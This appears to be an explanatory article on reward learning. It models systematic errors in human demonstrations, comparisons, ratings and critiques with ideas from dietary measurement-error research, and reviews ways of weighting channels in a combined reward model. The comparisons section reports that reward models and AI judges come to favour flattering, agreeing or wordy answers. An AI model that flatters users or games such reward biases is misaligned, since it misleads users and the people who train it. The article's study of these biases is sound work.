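# Weighting different kinds of human feedback when their errors are systematic

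## Four kinds of human feedback and two kinds of error

In reward learning, a machine learning algorithm uses human judgements to infer a function that scores behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as is usually the case for helpful answers or considerate driving. People can demonstrate the behaviour they want, choose between two attempts, rate a single attempt or explain in words what is wrong with it. Each of these feedback channels tends to err in its own direction, so anyone who combines them has to decide how much weight to give each. Collecting more data does not solve this problem, because errors that are always in the same direction do not average out. Epidemiologists who study diet have faced the same difficulty for decades with food questionnaires, food diaries and laboratory measurements, and much of the statistical vocabulary for it comes from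 them.

### What a reward learner does

The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward learner is the algorithm that fits the reward model. It takes a record of human judgements and produces a function that assigns a number to any answer, including answers that no person will ever read.

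That number stands in for the target reward r, which is how good the answer really is by the developers' standard. Nobody observes r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats it as a latent variable that the learner has to reconstruct from people's choices. The quality of the reconstruction matters a good deal in the final training step. If the scores favour long answers, for example, the language model learns to write long answers.

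To infer r from judgements, the learner needs an observation model, a formula for the probability of each possible judgement given r. Each channel has its own observation model.

### The four channels

Suppose an assistant has written two answers, A and B, to a question about a tax form, and a rater picks the better one. For comparisons like this the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

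P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The rationality coefficient β measures how closely choices follow the target reward. If A is better by one unit, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks it half the time. Liu and colleagues leave β out, which fixes it at 1; estimating it is a separate problem. Comparisons are popular partly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

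Demonstrations make more sense in a navigation task. A person steers a delivery robot through an office building to the lift, and the learner has to work out from the route what the person cares about. The usual assumption is that people choose better routes more often, but not always, and the formula for this is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann policy:

P(route) = exp(β·r(route)) / Σ exp(β·r(route′)), with the sum running over every route the person could have taken

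Suppose three routes take four, five and seven minutes, and the reward is minus the number of minutes. With β = 1, the person takes the fastest route about 70% of the time and the slowest 4% of the time. With β = 0.2, those figures become 42% and 23%. When only two routes exist, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so comparisons and demonstrations are both noisy choices, the first from two options and the second from an enormous set. Summing over the enormous set is seldom practical. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control and driving tasks, and handled demonstrations by pairing each one with a randomly generated trajectory and labelling the demonstration as preferred. The formula may also not describe people at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues,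 2023) notes that humans often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, a problem that no value of β can fix.

For ratings, the rater gives answer A a mark from 1 to 5. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the ordered-cutpoint model, in which r lies on a continuous line and four cutpoints t₁ to t₄ divide the line into five marks:

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(tₖ − r(A))

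With cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, an answer with r = 1 gets a 5 about 27% of the time and a 4 about 35% of the time. A stricter rater, whose cutpoints are all one unit higher, gives the same answer a 5 only 12% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues themselves apply the model to graded comparisons ("slightly better", "significantly better") by putting the cutpoints on the difference r(A) − r(B). They learn the cutpoints from the data, whereas earlier practice was to set the spacing by hand. On held-out data, their models predict the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. Metz and colleagues fit ratings as plain numbers by least squares, which is simpler but assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5 and that every rater uses the scale the same way.

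Critiques have no comparable formula, because a critique is text. Someone has to turn it into a score, a list of flagged errors or an edit before a standard reward learner can use it. Edits are the easiest case, since the rewritten answer can be treated as preferred to the original, which is how Metz and colleagues handle corrections. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses flagged errors. Its reward model writes a critique along with labels that mark stretches of the answer as positive or negative. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a score. Its reward model writes its own critique of two answers, another language model extracts the core arguments from that critique and from a human one, and their overlap determines whether the reward model receives a bonus.

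This conversion introduces errors in addition to any the human critic made. On 49 hand-labelled cases, the version that Wang and colleagues adopted classified the model's critiques correctly 86% of the time. The same language model was right only 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, without the human text to compare them with.

### Offset, scale, nuisance feature, noise

Fitted with one reward function for everybody, these formulas make people noisy but not slanted. A rater with a low β errs often, yet across many raters the better answer still wins more than half the time. Metz and colleagues kept to this picture when they tested how robust their learners were, since the noise they added was centred on zero, and they call for studies with human subjects to find out what real biases look like. A slant needs further terms:

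W = a + c·r + d·L + e

Here W is the recorded numerical judgement. For a comparison, W is the rater's impression of each answer, and the rater picks the answer with the higher W. Without the d·L term, this is the linear measurement error model in the National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, which also allows the measurement to depend on other variables. The offset a is a constant amount by which a rater or channel scores too high or too low. The scale c determines how much of a real difference appears in W, so with c = 0.5 an answer that is one unit better looks only half a unit better. L is a nuisance feature, a measurable property such as length that affects the feedback more than it affects the target reward, and d is the size of that excess. If longer answers really are somewhat more useful, r includes that part of the effect. The last term,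 e, is random error, which averages to zero over many judgements. The other departures from r are systematic error, or bias (b), which keeps the same direction however many judgements people supply.

These terms do not all do the same damage. Subtract the impression of B from the impression of A, and a disappears:

W(A) − W(B) = c·[r(A) − r(B)] + d·[L(A) − L(B)] + noise

Liu and colleagues likewise note that the Bradley-Terry likelihood stays unchanged when every reward shifts by the same amount. A positive scale c cannot reverse a preference on its own, and in comparison data it merges with β, but the nuisance term can reverse one. Suppose A is better than B by 0.3, B is 200 words longer, every 100 extra words add 0.2 to the impression, and c is 1. The difference is then 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and raters with β = 1 choose the better answer only 47.5% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, that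 share lies five standard errors below one half, so the data strongly favor the worse answer. A smaller c makes such reversals easier because it shrinks the real difference but not the length bonus.

The offset matters again when someone pools judgements from different sources. Suppose a strict rater marks everything half a point low and a lenient one marks everything half a point high. The offset cancels when we compare marks from the same rater. But if the strict rater marked all the answers from one model and the lenient rater marked all the answers from another, two equally good models would score a full point apart. The same problem arises between channels. Ratings and scores derived from critiques may each rank answers correctly, but if their zeros and scales differ, combining them in one training set can still produce nonsense.

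Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias the ratings share. Take 10,000 ratings of the same thing with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of their mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.02 to either side. If the ratings share a bias of 0.3, the whole interval misses the true value. A million ratings would cut the standard error to 0.001, but the bias would still be 0.3. Twelve unbiased ratings with the same spread have a standard error of 0.29, which is smaller than the bias of the 10,000. In *Reflection on modern methods*, van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) list the belief that large numbers compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths among epidemiologists. They explain that more data brings an estimate closer to its long-run value, which may not be the true one.

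Asking the same people again does not expose the bias either. According to the National Cancer Institute's primer, a study that only repeats a measurement cannot estimate the measurement's systematic error, because every repeat contains the same error. A rater's consistency with their own earlier marks is therefore evidence only about e.

### A diet questionnaire and a biomarker

Epidemiologists get around this by adding a different kind of measurement. The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of postmenopausal women, asked participants how often they ate each item on a list of foods. *Urinary Sugars* describes a biomarker study of 450 women from its observational cohort of 93,676. These women also drank doubly labelled water, which contains traceable forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The traceable hydrogen leaves the body only as water, while the oxygen leaves as both water and carbon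 dioxide. Researchers can use the difference to calculate how much energy a person burned over about two weeks, which equals the energy eaten if body weight holds steady.

*Estimation of Energy Intake by a Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports that the women's average intake was 1,455 kilocalories a day by questionnaire and 2,023 by biomarker, a shortfall of 28%. The shortfall was not uniform, so it does not cancel out in comparisons as a constant offset would. Prentice (2024), in *Intake Biomarkers for Nutrition and Health*, reports under-reporting of 30–40% among overweight and obese participants, and more under-reporting among younger women than older ones. Body mass corresponds to L here. Prentice's group found few associations between self-reported energy intake and cancer, heart disease or diabetes. When they first used the biomarker group to correct the self-reports, a method called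 regression calibration, most of the associations were strong and positive. Prentice cautions that these associations may reflect obesity itself and not energy intake, because the corrected values depended only weakly on what the women had reported and much more on their body mass.

The doubly labelled water served as the reference standard, a more expensive measurement that researchers treat as the true value or as an unbiased measure of it. The 450 women formed the validation sample, the subset with both the ordinary measurement and the reference. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) calls such a sample the ideal source of information about error. In reward learning, the counterpart would be a few hundred answers that ordinary raters have marked and specialists have checked at length.

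Some expensive measurements are not suitable as references. The 450 women also kept a food diary for four days, and the diaries gave 1,617 kilocalories. Nutrition researchers often use such records as a reference. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, call this kind of reference an "alloyed gold standard", the best practical instrument, though known to err. Compared with the diary, the questionnaire looks only 10% too low, because the diary also reads too low and so hides most of the questionnaire's error.

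Shared error is systematic error that two or more channels have in common, so that their agreement misleads. Ravelli and Schoeller (2020), in *Traditional Self-Reported Dietary Instruments Are Prone to Inaccuracies*, report strong agreement among diet recalls, diaries and questionnaires, though all three show systematic misreporting when researchers check them against biomarkers. The pattern holds for individuals as well as for averages. In the OPEN study, a validation study of 484 people in Maryland, the bias in a person's 24-hour recalls correlated with the bias in that person's questionnaire. Naska, Lagiou and Lagiou (2017), in *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research*, therefore doubt that recalls are a suitable reference for questionnaires. Similarly, raters who are impressed by length could carry that preference from their comparisons into their ratings and critiques,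 and all three channels would then agree because they share the same error.

Differential error is error that depends on something besides the true value, such as which model wrote the answer. Epidemiologists mostly use the term for errors that depend on the disease, as when patients remember their past diet differently from healthy people. The National Cancer Institute's primer gives an example closer to reward learning, in which people in different social groups report their own health outcome. The comparison between groups is biased if the groups misreport differently, but not if they all misreport alike. The same is true when raters compare two language models. If they mark every answer 0.2 too high, the difference between the models' scores doesn't change, but if they do so only for the model with the more confident tone, its score rises by 0.2 relative to the other's. A nuisance feature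 such as a confident tone biases the comparison in this way whenever one model's answers have more of it.

The analogy has two weak points. First, most epidemiological work on measurement error concerns error in a presumed cause, such as diet, while human feedback is an outcome, because it is what a reward learner tries to predict. In an ordinary linear regression, random error in the cause weakens the estimated relationship, but random error in the outcome only makes the estimate less precise. Systematic error in an outcome does bias the result, and according to the primer, relatively little has been written about correcting it. Second, r is probably less well defined for the quality of an answer than for energy burned over two weeks, which is a physical quantity. Van Smeden and colleagues assume an agreed underlying reality behind each measurement, and they concede that this is less reasonable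 for something like a complex disease. Answer quality is probably more like the disease, and developers who choose a reference standard for it are also deciding, in part, whose judgement counts.

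## Identifying the systematic errors in each kind of feedback

The measurement error model has a term d·L for a nuisance feature, but it does not specify what L is or whether d is positive. Only studies of each feedback channel can determine these. Many recent studies use an AI judge, a language model prompted to do a rater's job. AI judges are cheap and fast, but their biases need not match people's, and on some points they clearly differ.

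### Demonstrations

People have to plan a task before they demonstrate it, and they may plan badly. Suppose the delivery robot's driver reaches a junction where the left corridor takes one minute to the next door and six minutes after that, while the right corridor takes three minutes and then two. The right route is two minutes faster. But a myopic driver who gives the later minutes only 40% of their proper weight judges the left route as 1 + 0.4·6 = 3.4 minutes and the right as 3 + 0.4·2 = 3.8. With β = 1, this driver goes left 60% of the time. A learner that assumes noisy-rational choice predicts left only 12% of the time, and it can fit the data only by giving the left corridor a bonus worth 2.4 minutes.

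Over-optimism causes a different error. If a driver keeps trying a shortcut in the hope that a locked door will be open, they often have to turn back, and the learner infers that long detours don't bother them much. The controls can also mislead the learner, since a joystick that turns only in steps produces jerky routes that can be mistaken for a preference. The direction of each error follows from the formula, and most of the experiments on these errors use simulated planners.

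Some evidence about errors in written demonstrations comes from real people. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed eight widely used collections of video captions, which count as demonstrations because developers train video models to reproduce them. Many captions left out camera shake or changes of focus. Untrained annotators confused a camera moving forward with a lens zooming in, and some writers called a scene "inspiring", which other viewers may dispute. A learner that treats such captions as reliable will undervalue whatever the writers tend to omit. Cen, Li and colleagues attribute much of this to missing guidelines, but skill and effort also set limits. They found that writing a detailed caption of 200 to 400 words from scratch is demanding even for trained experts.

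Human annotators and AI models share one of the errors in the captions. When a person faces the camera, the hand on the right side of the frame is their left hand, but both annotators and models tend to call it the right hand. If a model drafts the caption and a person checks it, the two can agree and both be wrong.

According to Lambert's textbook, text from stronger language models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations for teaching a model to follow instructions, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Such text reflects the habits of the model that wrote it, so studies of human writers are of little use for identifying those habits.

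### Comparisons

Systematic errors in comparisons are usually attributed to style, especially length and agreement with the user. Lambert adds formatting and the opening words of an answer, and considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the closest check on real human labels in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a reward model on 15,000 labels from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. They then used an influence function to estimate how much each label raised the model's error on a separate set of examples. To detect length bias, they filled this set with pairs in which the better reply was short. To detect sycophancy, meaning flattery or uncritical agreement with the user, they used pairs in which the better reply was helpful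 and objective. They treated the labels that raised the error most on each set as suspected cases of that bias.

Four annotators judged the 100 worst suspects and 100 random labels in each experiment, without seeing the original choice:

| Experiment | Suspect labels judged wrong | Random labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 47 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Sycophancy | 55 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

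The method clearly finds labels that other people dispute. It is less certain whether flattery or length caused the original choices, because the annotators only picked the more helpful reply and two of the four helped write the study. Oddly, the annotators rejected 13 labels in one random column and 33 in the other, a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, even though both samples come from the same Anthropic dataset. Either the two training sets differed in quality or the annotators' standards did. The 100 worst labels out of 15,000 also don't show how common the bias is.

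A second result in the study is more informative about the direction of the errors. The reward model trained on the original labels picked the better reply 74% of the time when that reply was the more sycophantic one, and 63% when it was the less sycophantic one. A bias towards flattery would produce this gap, although the second figure rests on only 171 pairs. The model did not learn a general preference for long replies from these labels, since it picked the better reply 59% of the time when that reply was short and 42% when it was long.

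In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) also looked for a length effect in human comparisons and found no discernible difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. They had capped the answers at 128 tokens, around a hundred words, which left little room for the lengths to differ. Neither dataset rules out length bias elsewhere, but a developer should test for it before correcting it.

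There is somewhat better evidence that people favor replies that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing human comparisons, in which replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. The effect may depend on whether the person comparing the replies also wrote the prompt, since that person is then the user being flattered. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also choose the better reply.

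The order in which replies appear affects AI judges more than people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses data in which the order was random. People chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, but all three AI judges favoured it, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), AI judges saw each pair of texts in both orders. Position alone decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

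Order bias is easy to balance by showing each pair in both orders, so that each answer gets the position bonus equally often. The resulting signal is weaker, though. Suppose position decides 40% of the items and the judge picks the better answer in 80% of the rest. The better answer then wins 0.4·0.5 + 0.6·0.8 = 68% of the time, and a reward learner estimates a lower β for the judge. Length and flattery can't be balanced this way because they belong to the answer itself.

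### Ratings

Educational researchers call a rater's offset "severity" and have studied it in human examiners for about a century. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies their methods to 12 AI judges of school essays. On the 0–1000 scale of the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, the most and least severe judges differed by 219 points. On a second collection of essays, the spread among AI judges was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Careful training can therefore apparently remove most of the difference between people, at least on essays with a fixed marking scheme. The direction of the offset also varies with the task and the judge. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which fits a statistical model of severity, all nine AI models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person did.

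A rater can be biased for or against particular systems even when its average bias is small. *PsychAgent* (2026) compares an AI rater with human raters on sessions by several AI counsellors. The AI rater's scores were on average 0.022 points below those of one human rater, but they were 0.170 points lower for one counsellor, TheraMind, and slightly higher for two others. Subtracting the average bias would barely reduce this differential error.

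Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their separate marks for, say, accuracy, clarity and tone. The three marks then partly repeat the same judgment, so an error in the impression moves all of them in the same direction. Human raters are known to do this. *LLM Judges as Raters* at first suggested that AI judges had at least as much halo as trained people. A check that used the same marking scheme for both found no credible excess in the AI judges, and the question remains open.

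The upper limit of a rating scale can hide differences between answers. When Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 to 7, about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint. People gave a 7 to a large proportion of them, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI judge in the study, did so less than 5% of the time. The researchers take the high marks as a sign that the answers were good, which may be right, but a 7 cannot separate a good answer from an excellent one. Near the top of the scale, the coefficient c is close to zero, and the ratings make real improvements look worthless.

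### Rating and comparing the same answers

If each kind of feedback has its own errors, ratings and comparisons of the same answers should sometimes conflict. Bansal and colleagues tested this with answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. They collected ratings of single answers and, independently, comparisons of pairs, then converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer was rated higher. They report that the two disagreed in 58% of human cases and 59.4% of AI cases, but their tables swap these figures.

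The headline counts a tie in one channel and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Adding up the cells of the tables separates these cases from real reversals:

| Result for a pair of answers | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both channels | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one channel only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three quarters of the human disagreements therefore involve a tie. Even when both channels produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

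Much of this disagreement could be random error. The study also measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The result was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so agreement between the two kinds of feedback was about as high as agreement between people. This benchmark is rough, because a majority of three is steadier than a single judgement, but the 58% is poor evidence that ratings and comparisons measure different things.

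A later experiment in the study is better evidence. The study trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. People judged the picks against a reference model's answers. In direct comparisons, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two were nearly even, with the rating-trained model slightly ahead. The six-point gap in the direct comparisons is only about two standard errors, but it suggests that each reward model had learned something specific to the kind of feedback it was trained on. A developer who tests a reward model with that same kind of feedback would not notice this.

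It is unclear what that peculiar something is. According to the abstract, people rated denser answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing answers. But in an example in the main text, an answer won the comparison because it was dense and was rated lower for the same reason.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, manipulated the nuisance feature directly, with four open-weight AI models as judges. In one experiment they started from pairs of answers whose winner each judge had already picked. They had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. In comparisons the verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, and in ratings in about 9%. The three features had almost the same effect:

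| Feature added to the losing answer | Verdict flipped, comparisons | Verdict flipped, ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

This experiment had no independent measure of quality, so some of the rewrites may have been real improvements. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking the judges only whether answers obeyed formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers in each pair obeyed every rule. The judges gave both answers the same rating in 85–93% of cases, but when asked to compare them, they called a tie in only 2–7%, even though ties were allowed.

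Ratings may owe some of this advantage to their coarseness. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a confident tone adds 0.2 to the impression one of them makes. In a comparison, that 0.2 is the only difference, so it tends to decide the outcome. On a seven-point scale, both impressions will often round to the same mark, but a real 0.2 difference in quality would disappear in the same way. Tripathi and colleagues also tested confident answers that broke one, two or three of the rules, and they conclude that ratings reflected quality better as well. It is still an open question whether ratings make people less susceptible to a confident tone, as they seem to do for AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues (2024) on how assertive style sways people, but they did not test ratings with human raters.

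### Critiques

A critic can miss a fault, invent one, or name a real one without saying how to fix it. Missed faults make an answer look better than it is, and invented faults make it look worse. People miss some faults because they cannot check everything. Min and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, write that people struggle to judge summaries of long passages because they cannot read the whole source.

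Cen and colleagues measured what each kind of fault costs. Experts wrote critiques of captions drafted by an AI model, and the model revised the captions accordingly. A video model trained on the results could then tell a corrected caption from its draft 89.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The authors next had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in controlled ways and trained the model again:

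| Critiques used for training | Corrected caption identified |
|---|---|
| Expert critiques, checked by a second person | 89.8% |
| Expert critiques before that check | 73.1% |
| Suggested fix removed | 67.2% |
| A needed correction removed | 56.6% |
| A false point inserted | 47.1% |

An AI model produced the errors in the last three rows, so those rows show how much such errors would hurt, not how often people make them. The second row covers human experts, who were the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and had a month of paid training. A second reader's corrections to their first attempts still raised accuracy by almost 17 points.

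Limited evidence suggests that invented faults are rarer in human critiques. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), GPT-4 checked the problems that human assessors had reported in graduate students' essays and classified 8% of them as not present. The paper re-examined ten of these and found that six were present after all. Of the other four, three were comments apparently matched to the wrong place, and one was an assessor's error. If those ten are typical, about 3% of the reported problems were absent, and assessors had invented fewer than 1%.

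AI critics look worse. In *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one author read 25 critiques by a language model and found six too generic to be useful, five with faulty reasoning and five with factual errors. The samples are tiny and the tasks differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Many critics now start from an AI draft or suggestion and may defer to it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and decided whether a greenhouse gas figure attributed to an AI was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every error. People caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding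 of the rules to spot. Feedback from such reviewers would favour answers that are wrong in subtle ways.

Participants flagged less when they had to do the extra work of supplying the right figure for anything they flagged. They made fewer false flags as well as fewer correct ones, so accuracy did not fall; it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% without the requirement. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Written critiques have a similar bias towards acceptance, because writing a complaint takes more work than saying nothing.

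Participants' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. Those who liked the technology let more errors through, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. The experiment shows that people miss many errors in material labelled as coming from an AI, but because no group worked without suggestions, it cannot show how many they would have caught alone.

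Machine-suggested labels can also turn independent errors into shared ones. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which errors were more systematic when people corrected machine labels than when they labelled from scratch.

### Shared working conditions

Raters may also share errors because they work in similar circumstances. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress, fatigue or long exposure to disturbing material could change what people reward, for example by making them favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose a fraction f of the comparisons comes from people in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall probability then becomes

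p = p₀ + f·δ

where p₀ is the probability without the effect. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47.

Correlation between raters causes a separate problem because it reduces the effective number of independent judgements. If raters work in groups of n and their judgements within a group have correlation ρ, that number is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)·ρ. For 1,000 raters who each give one judgement, in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The standard error of a 50% share then rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. A three-point shift would be less than half a standard error, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate it as almost two.

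All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured ρ among people who compare AI answers, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis and proposes tests, such as whether preferences drift during a work session or change when the share of distressing prompts rises. Some of these tests require records for each rater, so only companies that keep such records could run them. The argument concerns comparisons, but if the same workforce also supplies ratings and critiques, the same shift could affect all three.

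The table below lists the likely errors by channel. The entries on shared channels are mostly inferences from how each error arises, because few studies have collected several kinds of feedback from the same people on the same answers.

| Channel | Likely nuisance feature | Direction of error | Channels that may share it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Delay before a cost arrives | Later costs count too little | Comparisons of long tasks | Reasoning and simulated people |
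| Demonstrations | Details that are hard to notice or name | Omitted details seem unimportant | Critiques, ratings | Moderate: hand inspection of real captions |
| Comparisons | Length | Usually assumed to favour longer answers | Ratings, critiques | Mixed for people; clear for AI judges |
| Comparisons | Agreement with the user | Favours agreement and flattery | Ratings, critiques | Moderate for people; clear for AI judges |
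| Comparisons | Confident tone | Favours assertive answers | Ratings, apparently less | Clear for AI judges; less direct for people |
| Comparisons | Order of presentation | Depends on the judge | None, if order is balanced | Strong for AI judges; no average effect in one human dataset |
| Ratings | Identity of the rater | Marks too high or too low | Critiques turned into scores | Strong for people and AI judges |
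| Ratings | Overall impression (halo) | Separate marks move together | Critiques | Long established for people; open whether AI judges are worse |
| Ratings | Closeness to the top of the scale | Differences between good answers vanish | Critiques that find no fault | Moderate: one human dataset |
| Critiques | Subtlety of the fault | Favours answers with subtle errors | All | Moderate: a large experiment on a related task |
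| Critiques | Invented or trivial faults | Counts against sound answers | Ratings, if the critic also gives a mark | Weak: very small samples |
| Critiques | A visible AI suggestion | Favours the suggestion | Any channel that displays one | Moderate, but without a control group |
| All | Shared working conditions | Unknown; perhaps favours emotional validation | All | Hypothesis only |

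## Combining several kinds of feedback in one reward model

A reward model can learn from several kinds of feedback at once, and the result depends on how much weight each kind gets. The developer sets the weights in some methods, while in others they follow from choices that look like technical details, such as the number of training steps, the scale of a score or an assumed level of noise. Nearly all the experiments come from robotics and simple control tasks, and most use simulated people.

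### Training in stages

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) describe the standard approach as training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on comparisons. They count the robotics paper *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2022) among the examples. This approach has no explicit weight, but the length of fine-tuning affects how much each kind of feedback counts. Suppose the demonstrations alone would set a reward-model parameter to 2, the comparisons alone would set it to 0, and each fine-tuning step closes 10% of the remaining gap. The parameter is 1.18 after 5 steps and 0.24 after 20, so the demonstrations' share of the result falls from 59% to 12%. Brown and colleagues warn that the model may forget information found only in the demonstrations.

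Their own algorithm, LEOPARD, trains on all the feedback together. On a simulated running task it scored 5,650, while the staged method scored from −389 to 1,540, depending on how many passes over the data it made in each round. On a four-legged walking task, the staged method did no better than −766 with four demonstrations and 512 comparisons, while its first stage alone reached 1,780 with eight demonstrations. The lower score is consistent with forgetting, although the staged version also had half as many demonstrations. LEOPARD also had the advantage of using a ranking of the demonstrations, which the staged method could not use.

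Some evidence supports collecting demonstrations first, which is a separate question from whether to train on them first. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) simulated a learner that could request either a demonstration or a comparison in small grid worlds. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at the start, and comparisons worked better for the final adjustments. However, the simulated answers contained no errors, and each one permanently ruled out every reward function that conflicted with it. If a real person gave a misleading demonstration, this method could rule out the correct reward function at the outset, and no later comparison would restore it.

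### Adding up the losses

A loss measures how badly the reward model predicts a set of feedback. Developers can compute one loss per channel and minimise the sum:

total loss = w₁·(loss on demonstrations) + w₂·(loss on comparisons) + w₃·(loss on ratings)

A reward model that combines several kinds of feedback weights them implicitly even if its loss has no explicit weights. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey add three losses, one for each kind of feedback. To compute the loss for a demonstration, they randomly distort the demonstrated path and train the reward model to score the original above each distorted copy. They point out that the designer can adjust the weight on demonstrations by changing the number of copies. They chose to give each kind of feedback equal importance.

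Suppose a person steers the delivery robot once and answers ten comparisons. Pairing the demonstration with 50 distorted copies of itself produces 50 of the 60 training pairs, while using five copies produces only 5 of 15, though the person has done the same work. If the person took a detour because they had forgotten about a door, all 50 pairs repeat that mistake.

Mehta and Losey had 15 simulated users each give a robot arm six pieces of feedback on carrying a cup of coffee. The arm learned better paths from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from six pieces of only one or two of these types. In a study with real people, robots using their method learned the intended tasks better than robots using rival methods. That study compared complete methods, so it does not show whether weighting the types of feedback equally was a good choice.

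Brown and colleagues instead weight each channel by how much data it has. They reason that a developer with 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration would care more about fitting the comparisons. This suits random error, but it also gives a biased channel more influence as its data grows. Even with unbiased simulated feedback, adding a channel did not reliably help. On a spacecraft landing task, eight demonstrations scored −34, while four demonstrations and 256 comparisons scored −140. On a running task, the mixture scored slightly higher than either channel alone.

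### Averaging separate reward models

Another option is to train one reward model per channel and average their scores. Each channel's weight then depends on the spread of its model's scores. If the rating model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the comparison model's have a standard deviation of 0.5, an improvement of one standard deviation raises the average by 1 point for ratings and 0.25 for comparisons, so ratings get four times the weight. Rescaling both models' scores to the same spread equalizes the weights, but it gives a channel of pure noise as much weight as an accurate one.

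Metz and colleagues tried averaging with their six simulated channels: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two in which the simulated person scored or compared whole clusters of similar situations. Each channel supplied 10,000 items for each of the ten tasks.

The experiments simulated human error by perturbing the underlying reward and deriving feedback from the perturbed values, so a comparison flipped mostly when the two options were nearly equal. They also added random noise to ratings, within the limits of the 1–10 scale, and randomly shifted the positions and actions recorded in demonstrations. Descriptions of clusters were the most robust to these errors, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward.

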